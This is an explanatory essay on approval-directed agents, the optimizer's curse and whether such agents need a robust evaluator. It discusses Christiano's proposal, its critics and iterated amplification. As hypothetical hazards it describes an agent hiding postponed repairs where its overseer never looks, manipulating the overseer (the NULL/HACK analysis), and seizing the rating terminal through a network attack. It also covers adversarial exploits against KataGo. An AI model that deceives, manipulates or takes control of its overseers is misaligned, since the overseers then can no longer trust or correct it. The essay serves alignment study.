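# Approval-directed agents and whether they still need a robust evaluator

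## What an evaluator is and when it has to be robust

An approval-directed agent is an AI that chooses each action by estimating how highly an overseer would rate it on reflection. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 as a safer alternative to agents that pursue their own goals. Critics, most prominently Alex Turner, reply that such an agent still maximizes its ratings and will search for actions that fool the rater. The dispute is about how good the rater has to be.

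### Agents, evaluators and scores

An agent is a system that chooses among options and acts on its choice. An action is a single step, such as sending an email or ordering a part, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to produce an outcome. An evaluator scores actions, plans or outcomes. It can be a person with a marking sheet, a second AI model that imitates the person's marks, or a formula. The score is a number that should reflect how good the option really is. An overseer is a human evaluator, with or without AI help, whose approval the designers want the agent to follow.

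Suppose a software agent draws up maintenance plans for a town's bridges, and an engineer scores each plan out of 100. The town can use the scores in two ways. The agent *chooses by the score* if it compares the scores of several plans, or its own predictions of those scores, and carries out the plan with the highest. The developers *train the agent on the score* if they let it act, collect scores for what it did, and have an algorithm adjust its inner workings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely; the engineer is not needed after training.

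How an agent was trained leaves open what it bases its choices on. OpenAI's alignment blog recalls an agent that was rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behaviour in training looked correct, but it had learned nothing about coins. An agent can also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. So we can't assume that an agent trained on approval chooses by approval. It might, or it might have learned to prefer sound bridges, or to follow some habit that happened to be rewarded.

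### The optimizer's curse

Now suppose the agent chooses the plan with the highest score, and the engineer's error on any given plan averages out to zero. The winning plan is still usually worth less than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general effect, which is that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased.

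*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest mark A and the plan that is truly best B. A's mark is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so the engineer's error on A (its mark minus its true value) is at least as large as her error on B. Which plan is B doesn't depend on her marks, so her error on B averages zero. Her error on A must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever chance errors affect which plan gets the highest mark.

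How much more depends on the number of options. Take plans that are all equally good, and errors that are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ, the usual measure of their spread. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, put the average overestimate of the winner at 0.56σ for two plans, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten. For larger numbers there is a simple ceiling. With N options, the largest error is on average at most

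σ√(2 ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a derivation of a few lines. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of δ times each error. For normal errors each term of that sum averages at most exp(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms gives a ceiling of (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2 on the average largest error, and the choice of δ that makes this smallest, √(2 ln N)/σ, yields the formula.

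For N = 10, ln N is about 2.30 and the ceiling is 2.15σ. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8 and the ceiling is 5.26σ. If the engineer's marks are typically off by 5 points, the best-looking of ten plans has an average error of at most about 11 points, and the best-looking of a million at most about 26. The ceiling grows slowly, since considering a hundred thousand times as many plans multiplies it by less than two and a half. It is loose when there are few options (the exact value for ten is 1.54σ, as above), and Hu and Tang (2026) caution in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it approximates the true average well only when there are many.

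The formula rests on assumptions, and some matter more than others:

- The errors average zero, follow the normal curve, and have a spread no greater than σ.
- Independence is not needed for the ceiling to hold, but it is needed to come near it. An engineer who is in a good mood all morning lifts every mark alike, which leaves the ranking as it was. Smith and Winkler accordingly expect shared errors to shrink the curse.
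- The winner's overestimate equals the largest error only if the options are equally good. When one plan is plainly better than the rest, it tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give the average overestimate for three options as 0.85σ when their true values coincide, 0.54σ when the values lie one σ apart and 0.07σ when they lie three σ apart.
- Whoever puts forward the options does so without knowing where the errors are.

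The last of these is the one an intelligent agent can break. It is easy to miss because people take it for granted in most statistical uses.

### When an overestimate becomes a bad choice

A bridge plan can be a good choice even if its mark is too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be sensible. If all the marks are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest mark is still the best bet, but the town should expect less from it than the mark suggests.

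Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, make this precise for a selection rule that accepts only options above a threshold score and keeps raising that threshold. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) When merit and error are both normally distributed and merit varies more than error, the average merit of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If merit and error are also independent, the fraction of a very high score that comes from merit is the variance of merit divided by the sum of both variances. For example, if merit has twice the variance of error, two thirds of a very high score comes from merit.

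Other kinds of error do more harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Goodhart's Curse*, imagines five actions that are each worth $10, with estimates that scatter by $2, and five that each lose $20, with estimates that scatter by $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate will belong to one of the losing actions. Here the curse changes which action is chosen, because the search favours the options whose value is most uncertain to the evaluator. Heavy-tailed errors, in which enormous mistakes are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur on options of low merit. As the threshold for acceptance rises, the average merit of the accepted options falls towards zero, and nearly all of a very high score is error.

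Smith and Winkler proposed treating each score as noisy evidence, combining it with a prior estimate of how good such options tend to be, and choosing by the corrected score. This shrinks extreme scores from unreliable estimates the most, so Yudkowsky's wild estimates no longer rank first. Yudkowsky objects that the correction is only as good as the prior and the assumed noise levels, and that a wide enough search will find any flaws in them. That seems right, but it matters for searches over a vast range of plans and hardly at all for a manager comparing ten bids.

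### Three ways for an evaluator to fail

With this in hand it is possible to separate three failures that a phrase like "the evaluator was wrong" runs together.

*Ordinary error* is a wrong score on an option that wasn't selected for its score. For example, the engineer misreads a figure in a plan and gives the plan 74 when it deserved 70. Such errors vary in size and can cost money, but unbiased ones cancel out over many plans.

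*Error found by selection* is the optimizer's curse. The agent drafts a thousand plans in good faith and submits the one with the highest score, which is inflated because the agent selected on it. Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Another 600 questions, not used for selection, gave a fairer estimate of accuracy. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. A more precise evaluator, with 256 questions, reduced the error to 1 to 5 points. A fresh evaluator also helped. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

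Fresh scoring corrects chance errors but not errors that an evaluator makes the same way every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case with no noise and unlimited data in which a fitted model with a good record picks an option whose real yield is zero. The model had the wrong shape, and maximizing its predictions led to the region where the shape mattered. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this pattern "extremal" and distinguish it from the "regressional" kind, in which selection merely picks up noise. Both kinds count as error found by selection, because the search reached the mistake without being directed at it.

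The formula above doesn't cover *error sought by the agent*, where the agent chooses a plan because the evaluator will misjudge it. Suppose the bridge agent has worked out that the engineer never opens the appendix, so it moves the postponed repairs there to get a high mark. The danger now depends on the worst mistake the agent can discover and trigger, rather than on the typical size of the engineer's mistakes or the number of plans she reads. The agent may succeed at the first attempt. Asking the engineer to mark the plan again the next day won't help, because she will skip the appendix again.

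Manheim and Garrabrant's "adversarial" category covers situations of this sort, in which an agent with its own aims acts knowing that someone else will select on a metric. Their best-known example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that their results assume no adversarial player. The mathematics of selection is therefore little reason for reassurance here, even if it suggests that normal errors are a mild problem.

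Training on a score makes this distinction somewhat less clear. FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, points out that when an overseer supplies the training signal, training rewards exploiting the overseer's mistakes, even if the "adversary" is only a simple optimization algorithm. An agent can learn the appendix trick as a habit without understanding why it works. In that case, the training algorithm has found the error by selection. An agent that understands the evaluator can also find tricks that never came up in training.

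### What robustness asks for

An *adversarial input* is an action or plan that gets a high score because the evaluator errs on it, not because it is good. Blind search occasionally finds such inputs, but an agent that models its evaluator can construct them deliberately. A *robust evaluator* is one whose errors the agent cannot find and exploit, however hard it searches.

Robustness is a different demand from accuracy. An engineer whose scores are often off by five points may be robust enough if no one can predict the errors. An engineer who is right about 9,999 plans in 10,000 is not robust if the agent can work out which plan is the exception. FAR.AI reports that its researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of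 KataGo, which shows that a program with excellent average performance can still have a weakness that an opponent can find. The comparison is limited because KataGo plays a game rather than judging plans, and the adversary could practise against it freely, which an agent facing a human overseer might not be able to do.

Whether an evaluator is robust also depends on the agent. According to FAR.AI, the danger depends on how much computing power the agent has for devising an exploit, how much it knows about the evaluator, and whether it has any incentive to try. An evaluator that is robust against one agent can therefore fail against a more capable one. FAR.AI sets a lower bar than the definition above and would consider the problem solved if no one could in practice exploit a system to catastrophic effect, even if bounded losses were still possible.

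An agent that maximizes a written goal seems to need a nearly fully robust evaluator. The goal is itself the evaluator, and the agent searches all the plans it can think of for the one that scores highest. If the goal is a formula that counts smiles as a stand-in for happiness, the result could be Yudkowsky's example of a world full of microscopic smiley faces, which scores very well and contains no happiness. The agent need not be hostile to anyone or regard this result as a trick, because it judges plans only by their score, even when a high-scoring plan isn't what the people who wrote the formula wanted. A more capable agent can find more such plans, so the formula has to remain a good stand-in for happiness across every plan the agent can find, including those that its writers never imagined.

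An approval-directed agent has an overseer instead of such a formula, and the overseer can consider a proposed action and reject it. But the agent still picks the action it expects to score highest, and the overseer makes mistakes. Does this agent need a robust evaluator too?

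## Christiano's 2014 proposal for an approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano published the design in December 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment). Most people who worried about AI at the time expected capable machines to pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano proposed a machine that would choose the action its owner would most approve of, rather than pursue the outcome its owner would most approve of.

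### Arthur and Hugh

In the design, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, he estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't need to be present, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say.

The program is short if it can use an AI that answers questions in plain English. For each possible action, the program asks the AI to predict the score between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It then carries out the action with the highest expected score.

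Christiano points out that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities caps the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur won't play a sacrifice he knows is winning if Hugh would call it a blunder even after long thought. He also won't play it if Hugh would recognise it as brilliant but Arthur fails to predict this. Christiano says that Arthur therefore makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them. That is slightly misleading, because Arthur's own opinion of a move plays no part in the choice. He uses his ability only to predict Hugh's opinion. If Arthur can tell that a move loses and that Hugh would love it anyway, the rule has him play it, so the cap doesn't limit how bad his actions can be.

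Hugh could benefit from an assistant who is no better than he is, partly because the real Hugh does hardly any work and so can oversee many Arthurs at once. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend much longer on each decision than a real person could, with computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can rate each choice about which line of play to examine instead of the final move. An Arthur who makes billions of such choices a second, each as good as Hugh's considered judgment, could play far better than Hugh. Hugh can also improve over time, since Arthur can help him judge or can oversee a more capable successor.

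The fine-grained version raises the cap but makes the design somewhat less safe. Christiano acknowledges that a system made of approval-directed parts may reach decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considers this an advantage. But the system can then act on a decision Hugh doesn't understand, so any protection he provides has to come from his ratings of the parts.

Some sympathetic readers still see the cap as an open problem. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the basic idea but rejects the training methods that Christiano later built on it (the "IDA" of the title). He imagines an AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and is considering a plan about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up to represent a concept that the human overseer has never encountered, and so the overseer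 can't tell whether the plan is any good. More hours of thought would help only if Hugh could use them to learn what the AI has learned.

### The claimed advantages

Christiano's main argument for rating actions is that outcomes are too hard to rate, while actions are more manageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. For an agent that pursues outcomes, this requires an overseer who could in principle evaluate the entire future of the universe.

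*Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's 2015 follow-up on Arbital, illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough reflection, but to guide an AI's choice, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. Suppose the AI's evidence gives box A a 70% chance of holding the diamond. An overseer who has the same evidence and weighs it properly will favour A, so an agent that predicts the overseer's verdict makes the same choice as one that predicts where the diamond is. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but no more. This is much less than knowing the whole future, but it is still a great deal if the AI has read more than any person could.

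Another advantage is that the designers avoid locking in their mistakes. An agent with a goal generally tries to keep that goal, so a machine with the wrong one may never correct itself. Mistakes in less visible choices can also be locked in, such as the agent's decision theory, its prior beliefs or its attitude to infinite quantities. Arthur has few such commitments. If his decision theory recommended something repugnant, Hugh would give the action a low rating and Arthur wouldn't take it. Arthur would also revise his own reasoning, or switch to a different overseer, if Hugh approved. Christiano expects the agent to accept correction for the same reason. An agent that believes it could do more good by staying on will still shut down if the user would rate shutting down more highly.

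One reader objected that permission to change the overseer creates an opening for attack. A manipulator who gets Hugh to approve a single action, the handover, doesn't have to influence any of Arthur's later decisions. Christiano's plan does depend on early overseers' ability to tell a real improvement from a false one. He supports this mainly by suggesting that small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and that increasingly capable assistants can help with each change.

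Christiano also expects the design to "fail gracefully". He predicts that if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will merely be lackadaisical, and Hugh will soon notice and correct the mistake. But a machine with a badly specified goal has a motive to hide the problem. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than expected, the only consequence is that he can't use all of his intelligence.

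Arbital's *Act based agents* extends this argument to a wider class. Christiano calls an agent "act-based" if it serves the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. The page lists three kinds: approval-directed agents, imitation learners (which take the action the user would tell them to take) and narrow value learners (which take the action the user would prefer them to take). An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user is not something he would approve of, do himself or want done. Christiano pictures the correct interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a "massive crater" of interpretations good enough to start from. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, which in time leads it to the right behaviour.

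This is convincing for ordinary errors. A somewhat inaccurate model of Hugh will still rank murder far below asking a question. It's less convincing when Arthur searches widely, because a superficial Hugh approves of whatever looks good at a glance. If Arthur compares five actions, the result is sloppy work, but if he compares five million, he will find the one that looks best at a glance, and the optimizer's curse is especially strong when ratings are careless. Christiano allows that Hugh might fail to notice the mistake if he deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. A superficial Hugh could approve of such actions without realising. An imitation learner is less exposed to this problem because it reproduces what the user would say instead of ranking options by a score.

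Christiano considers it a fundamental drawback of all act-based agents that they have only as much foresight as their user. He thinks this is in some sense why they are robust. The user must be roughly an intellectual peer of the system, though "within striking distance" is enough. For instance, it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds.

Christiano admits that he can't say exactly what separates approval-directed agents from ordinary goal-directed ones. A chess player may have preferences about the next move (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop), the result of the game, and the fulfilling life that winning might contribute to. There is no sharp line between these preferences, and it isn't clear at which point errors become dangerous.

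### How Hugh should rate a risky bridge

Hugh can't rate an action sensibly without considering its consequences, so Christiano tells him to give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. In simple situations, Hugh can give 1 to the best action and 0 to all the others. If Arthur could predict every rating exactly, that would be enough for him to do what Hugh would have instructed. Usually he can't, so it matters how Hugh uses the numbers between 0 and 1.

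In the example on Arbital, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Say that the alternative is a slow but safe detour. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best, the expected ratings are:

- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

So Arthur drives across. He would do so at any risk of collapse below 50%, because the ratings record only which action is better, not by how much.

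One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose Hugh rates the detour 0.999 in every case, and rates crossing 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now less than 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. He would cross only if the risk of collapse were below 1 − 0.999, or one in a thousand, so Hugh sets the acceptable risk when he chooses the detour's rating.

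The other remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision based on what Arthur knew. Hugh may know that the bridge is sound, but Arthur didn't, and with a 1% risk of death the detour was the better choice. Hugh therefore rates the detour 1 and the crossing 0. Christiano recommends using both remedies, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

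In the version that went wrong, Hugh knew the truth about the bridge and always rated the best action highest. An evaluator can therefore be right every time about which action is best and still lead an agent into a reckless one, even without adversarial input.

### Learning approval from examples

A machine that doesn't share our concepts can't answer a question about what Hugh would say. It has to learn what his approval is from examples, a case Christiano says he feels "less comfortable" with. On Arbital he describes the procedure as a loop:

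1. Arthur maintains a probabilistic model of two series. One is observation[T], which is what his sensors record at time T. The other is approval[T](a), which is the rating of action a at time T.
2. At time T, he takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a).
3. The clock moves on and he records observation[T+1].
4. Hugh may enter a rating for any time and any action, including actions that Arthur didn't take. Arthur updates his model and returns to step 2.

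The proposal is unusual in using ratings for actions not taken. Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that acts to maximize its total future reward. If a person enters the rewards at a terminal, AIXI has a reason to seize the terminal. If Arthur is clever enough, he also learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will later type in. But Christiano claims that, unlike AIXI, Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

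A reader challenged this claim, arguing that Arthur looks just like an AIXI that cares only about its next reward, and that such an agent would still take over the terminal if one action were enough. The reader added that one action might be enough, since it could launch a network attack that cuts Hugh off, takes as long as necessary to gain control of the terminal, and then enters the maximum rating for that action.

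Christiano agreed that Arthur shares some of the faults of a one-step AIXI, but said the two differ. Arthur's choice can affect his action's rating in two ways. It determines which action's rating counts, and it may also change the ratings themselves by changing Hugh. A one-step reward maximizer considers both effects, while Arthur considers only the first. Christiano gave the example of an action X that would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, the reward maximizer does X, because doing X would get a rating of 0.7 and doing Y only 0.6. Arthur does Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher whether or not his ratings have gone up. Arthur can make this comparison only if Hugh rates both actions, including the one Arthur doesn't take.

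The reader then asked about an argument so persuasive that it would convert Hugh to alien values and make him approve of Arthur. Christiano answered with a choice between two actions, doing nothing (NULL) and manipulating Hugh (HACK), which gives four ratings. He left them as unknowns, but numbers make the structure easier to see:

| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
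| Hugh after manipulation | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A one-step reward maximizer would get 0.9 from the normal Hugh for NULL and 1.0 from the manipulated Hugh for HACK, so it hacks. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that Hugh will have been manipulated by the time he gives his ratings, and uses the same p for both actions. NULL has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.9 − 0.7p. HACK has an expected rating of 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p, or 0.1 + 0.9p. HACK has the higher expected rating if p is above 0.5. (Christiano's reply as posted swaps p and 1 − p, but his conclusion fits this version.)

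However, p depends on what Arthur himself will do. If he starts out thinking that manipulation is unlikely, say 2%, NULL comes out far ahead, so he does nothing and his prediction is right. If he starts at 90%, HACK wins by 0.91 to 0.27, so he manipulates Hugh and this prediction is also right. A takeover can therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Christiano conceded this and said that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine which prediction prevails.

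Arthur hacks when p exceeds m/(m + m′), where m is the margin by which the normal Hugh prefers NULL and m′ is the margin by which the manipulated Hugh prefers HACK. Both margins are 0.8 in the table, so the threshold is 50%. If the normal Hugh preferred NULL by a margin of only 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

Christiano thought the main danger came from outsiders. An outsider who expects to gain control of the terminal could plan to enter high ratings for whatever actions helped him gain it. If Arthur foresees those ratings, he might take those actions and so give the outsider control.

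He suggested two stronger protections. The designers can keep each action too small to contain a whole takeover. They can also define approval as the rating that Hugh would give if the action didn't happen, which sets p to zero, leaves only the top row of the table, and removes a motive for tampering with Hugh. This definition is harder to teach by example than to state, because Hugh has already experienced any action that he rates after Arthur takes it. All of this also assumes that the normal Hugh recognises HACK. If he would mistakenly give a high rating to a disguised version, Arthur chooses it even when p is zero.

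### Approval of each step of reasoning

Christiano saw in 2014 that Arthur might exploit mistakes in Hugh's ratings. In the essay on Arbital, he notes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. His answer was internal approval-direction, in which the overseer's approval guides the agent's thinking as well as its outward actions.

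To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run and which possibilities to examine. In the basic design, he runs a calculation because it will improve his prediction, so his thinking is goal-directed even if his actions aren't. Under internal approval-direction, he runs it because Hugh would approve of it. Christiano argues that such an agent wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the reasoning that leads to the exploit.

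The bridge-maintenance agent described earlier moved postponed repairs to an appendix because the engineer never opened it. To do this, the agent had to look for a place where she would miss the bad news. She would have rated the finished plan highly, but she would have rejected that reasoning if she had seen it. An internally approval-directed agent would therefore never reach the plan. This is an advantage because the intention to deceive is often easier to see in the reasoning than in the result.

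Christiano's only test of whether a step of reasoning is approved is the rating Hugh would give it, but Hugh often can't judge a step on its own. For example, a considerate author and a deceitful one could both ask, "Which pages does she read most closely?" To rate the question, Hugh has to follow the thoughts around it and learn what it is for. Christiano suggests giving Hugh the time and resources to do this, or having him approve only of changes to Arthur's thinking that he could understand. Some errors would still get through. If an agent drafts a thousand plans in good faith and submits the one that looks best, that plan's score will be inflated, yet Hugh would have no objection unless he objected to so wide a search. Internal approval-direction is therefore a much weaker defence against errors introduced by selection than against errors that the agent seeks.

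A reader objected that the proposal only moves Hugh's errors from judging actions to judging steps of reasoning. If Arthur picks each step by its expected rating, he is maximizing over steps, and Hugh will be wrong about some of those too. *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts of this kind. One is that the agent is supposed to avoid maximizing a score because its overseer disapproves of that, but nobody has specified the mathematics it would use instead, so it may turn out to be a maximizer after all.

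Christiano could reply that the lower level is safer because a single step of reasoning leaves little room for a trick. An agent that wanted to search for steps that Hugh misjudges would also need many further steps to do so, and Hugh would have to misjudge all of those too. This seems plausible for a deliberate search, but it assumes that Hugh's errors about reasoning are few and scattered, and the essay provides no evidence of that.

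The proposal also risks an infinite regress, because predicting whether Hugh would approve of a thought is itself a thought. If that thought needed approval too, Arthur could never begin. Christiano replies that the chain ends in any agent. Arthur and goal-directed programs alike copy data from one part of the processor to another because that is the next instruction. Above that level are simple rules of thumb that the agent follows without considering their purpose. Christiano gives an example from his own programming, a function that had to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He had written a crude rule, but he could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice and refer uncertain cases to him.

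So the regress ends in rules that the agent follows without consulting anyone's approval, and the origin of those rules matters. If Hugh's own choices shaped them, as in the programming example, they still reflect his approval. But if training kept a rule because it led to highly rated final actions, the agent may exploit Hugh's blind spots just by following it, as it could with the appendix trick, without any scheming thought for him to reject.

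In his 2015 essay on Arbital, Christiano describes two standards for an agent's internal decisions. Both use V(a), which is how good the human operator would consider action a upon reflection. Under the first, an internal decision is good if it leads to a final action with a high V. Under the second, each internal decision i also has its own function Vᵢ, which rates the options for that decision directly. Christiano prefers separate functions where they are feasible, but warns that an algorithm such as backpropagation (the usual way of working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network) may capture them so crudely that the designers end up using V alone.

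Protection against exploitation depends on which function rates the agent's thoughts. A good function Vᵢ gives a low rating to a thought that locates Hugh's blind spot, but V alone gives it a high rating because it leads to an action Hugh would approve of. Christiano nevertheless writes that relying on V alone doesn't seem problematic to him, because if the agent's internal reasoning is bad, for example because it uses a faulty decision theory, the resulting bad actions will score badly and the agent won't take them. This is a good answer to worries about faulty reasoning, but it doesn't address exploitation, in which a bad action scores well.

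### Christiano's doubts and changes of mind

The 2014 essay on Arbital ends with three main concerns. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, and that examples could define approval without a vocabulary shared by people and machines. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He thought this was probably the most important question and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In the later discussion, he said his largest concern was that approval-directed steps might not add up to approval-directed behaviour as reliably as goal-directed steps add up to the pursuit of a goal.

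Christiano also worried that if Hugh thought for a very long time, or discovered that he existed only in a thought experiment, he might stop caring about the real world or decide that he lived in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This precaution is sensible but gives up some of the extra ability that the hypothetical Hugh was supposed to gain from thinking at length.

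Christiano later reversed his 2014 view that black-box search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. Such a search generates many candidate agents, tests their behaviour and keeps the best, without anyone understanding how they work inside. He argued that data on approval would be scarce, and that the search would tend to produce agents that internally pursued whatever measure of approval it used. He also argued that agents that maximized reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximize it. At the time, he thought people were unlikely to build AI this way.

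In a note he added to the essay by 2016, Christiano withdrew this conclusion. He now believed that black-box search or stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to improve its score) could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority had become either handling this setting or finding out exactly what stood in the way. In another note, he described this kind of training as most similar to learning from examples. The change brought the proposal closer to how developers build AI, but also made it depend on the version he had said he wouldn't want to use when the stakes were high. He didn't explain in the note how to overcome the earlier obstacles.

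By 2015, critics were saying that the approach hid the difficulties of AI control instead of solving them. Christiano replied in the second essay on Arbital, where he divided the objections into two groups. The first is that even if designers had an optimizer, a device that takes a description of any function and finds an input that gives a high value, they would still have to define V, the function that represents approval. The second is that building a safe optimizer may be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI. Christiano accepted that both were serious, but argued that they apply equally to goal-directed agents and that a better theory of rational agency, which many researchers were then looking for, wouldn't do much to resolve either.

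Separating the problem of defining V from the problem of building the optimizer is useful, but the two are not independent. A more capable agent finds more of its evaluator's errors, so progress on the optimizer makes V harder to define correctly.

Defining V means saying who "the operator" is and what counts as reflection. Christiano preferred to avoid both philosophical questions through supervised learning, in which people rate actions and a model learns to predict their ratings. He acknowledged that a system that aims for high ratings from real people has an incentive to influence them. The incentive applies when the system shows a person an action, not when it carries the action out, but it may still favour actions that distort people's judgment as soon as they see them. Christiano noted that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Byrnes raises the related problem that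 a real person can't inspect the billions of plans an AI may consider, so a learned substitute has to do it, and its judgments may differ from the person's.

Supervised learning also requires the reflection to actually take place. Instead of Hugh thinking for a hypothetical century, Christiano had in mind a person spending something more like a week working through a decision with the help of existing AI systems. He called it a "big open question" whether the person would then know enough to judge what the AI should do.

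## Amplified overseers built from copies of the agent

In 2014, Christiano suggested that the overseer, Hugh, might become good enough by getting help from the agent, Arthur. *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, which he wrote on Arbital soon after the original proposal, starts from the claim that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if it thinks for long enough. The smarter agent can then help to oversee one that is smarter still. This continues until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how capable the agents can become.

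An *amplified overseer* is a person who rates an agent's actions with the help of AI systems, often copies of that agent. If the proposal works, it makes the evaluator's job much easier. Hugh and his assistants only have to withstand the next agent, which is a little more capable than his current assistants, rather than every agent anyone could build.

### One round of amplification

Suppose the town's engineer already trusts one version of the bridge-maintenance agent and wants to train a better one. A round could go like this:

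1. The new agent proposes a plan.
2. The engineer starts several copies of the trusted version and gives each of them part of the review. One reads the appendix that she never opens, another compares the repair dates with the inspection records, and another looks for reasons to reject the plan.
3. She reads their reports, asks further questions and rates the plan.
4. The developers train the new agent on her rating.
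5. When the new agent is better than the old one and she trusts it, its copies become her assistants and another round begins.

One of the copies reads the appendix, so the agent can no longer hide postponed repairs there, provided the copy tells the overseer what it found. She trained that copy on her approval too, so its honesty depends on how well the earlier round of training went.

In the essay on Arbital, Hugh can consult Arthur before he rates an action. Hugh also oversees this second Arthur, and can consult a third to do so, and so on without end. Nobody has to carry out the whole chain, because Arthur can learn Hugh's judgments from examples. Arthur isn't much help at first, but as he learns, he and Hugh together become a better overseer, which gives Arthur better training data.

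Reviews by many copies take a lot of resources, so Christiano's later, more concrete version uses them sparingly. The agent usually just acts, but occasionally a human operator reviews the proposed action with as many assistants as necessary and scores it between −1 and 1. The agent learns to choose the action that would score highest if it were reviewed. If a review takes 50 times the resources of an action and the operator reviews one action in a hundred, oversight increases total resource use by 50%.

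*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the later form of the idea, gives a compact notation for the round. If H is the human and A[n] is the agent after n rounds, then

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The *amplify* step gives the human many copies of the current agent. The *distil* step then trains a single, faster agent to do the work of that slow group. Amplification produces the new ability, and distillation puts it in an agent that needs little enough compute to be copied in the next round. Christiano calls this procedure iterated distillation and amplification, the "IDA" that Byrnes rejects.

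### Imitating the overseer or seeking its approval

*Distil* can mean two quite different kinds of training, which Hubinger (2020) calls imitative amplification and approval-based amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

In imitative amplification, the agent learns to give the answer that the human and copies of the agent would have given together. Perfect training would eventually lead to what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Hugh is consulting a copy of Hugh, who is consulting further copies, and together they form an enormous tree of people who divide a problem into smaller questions and pass the answers back up.

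Reaching this limit exactly would take infinite data, model size and training time. It is still a useful ideal because people do all the thinking in the tree. Hubinger hopes that developers could make HCH safe by controlling what those people do, though he acknowledges that the people might collectively follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

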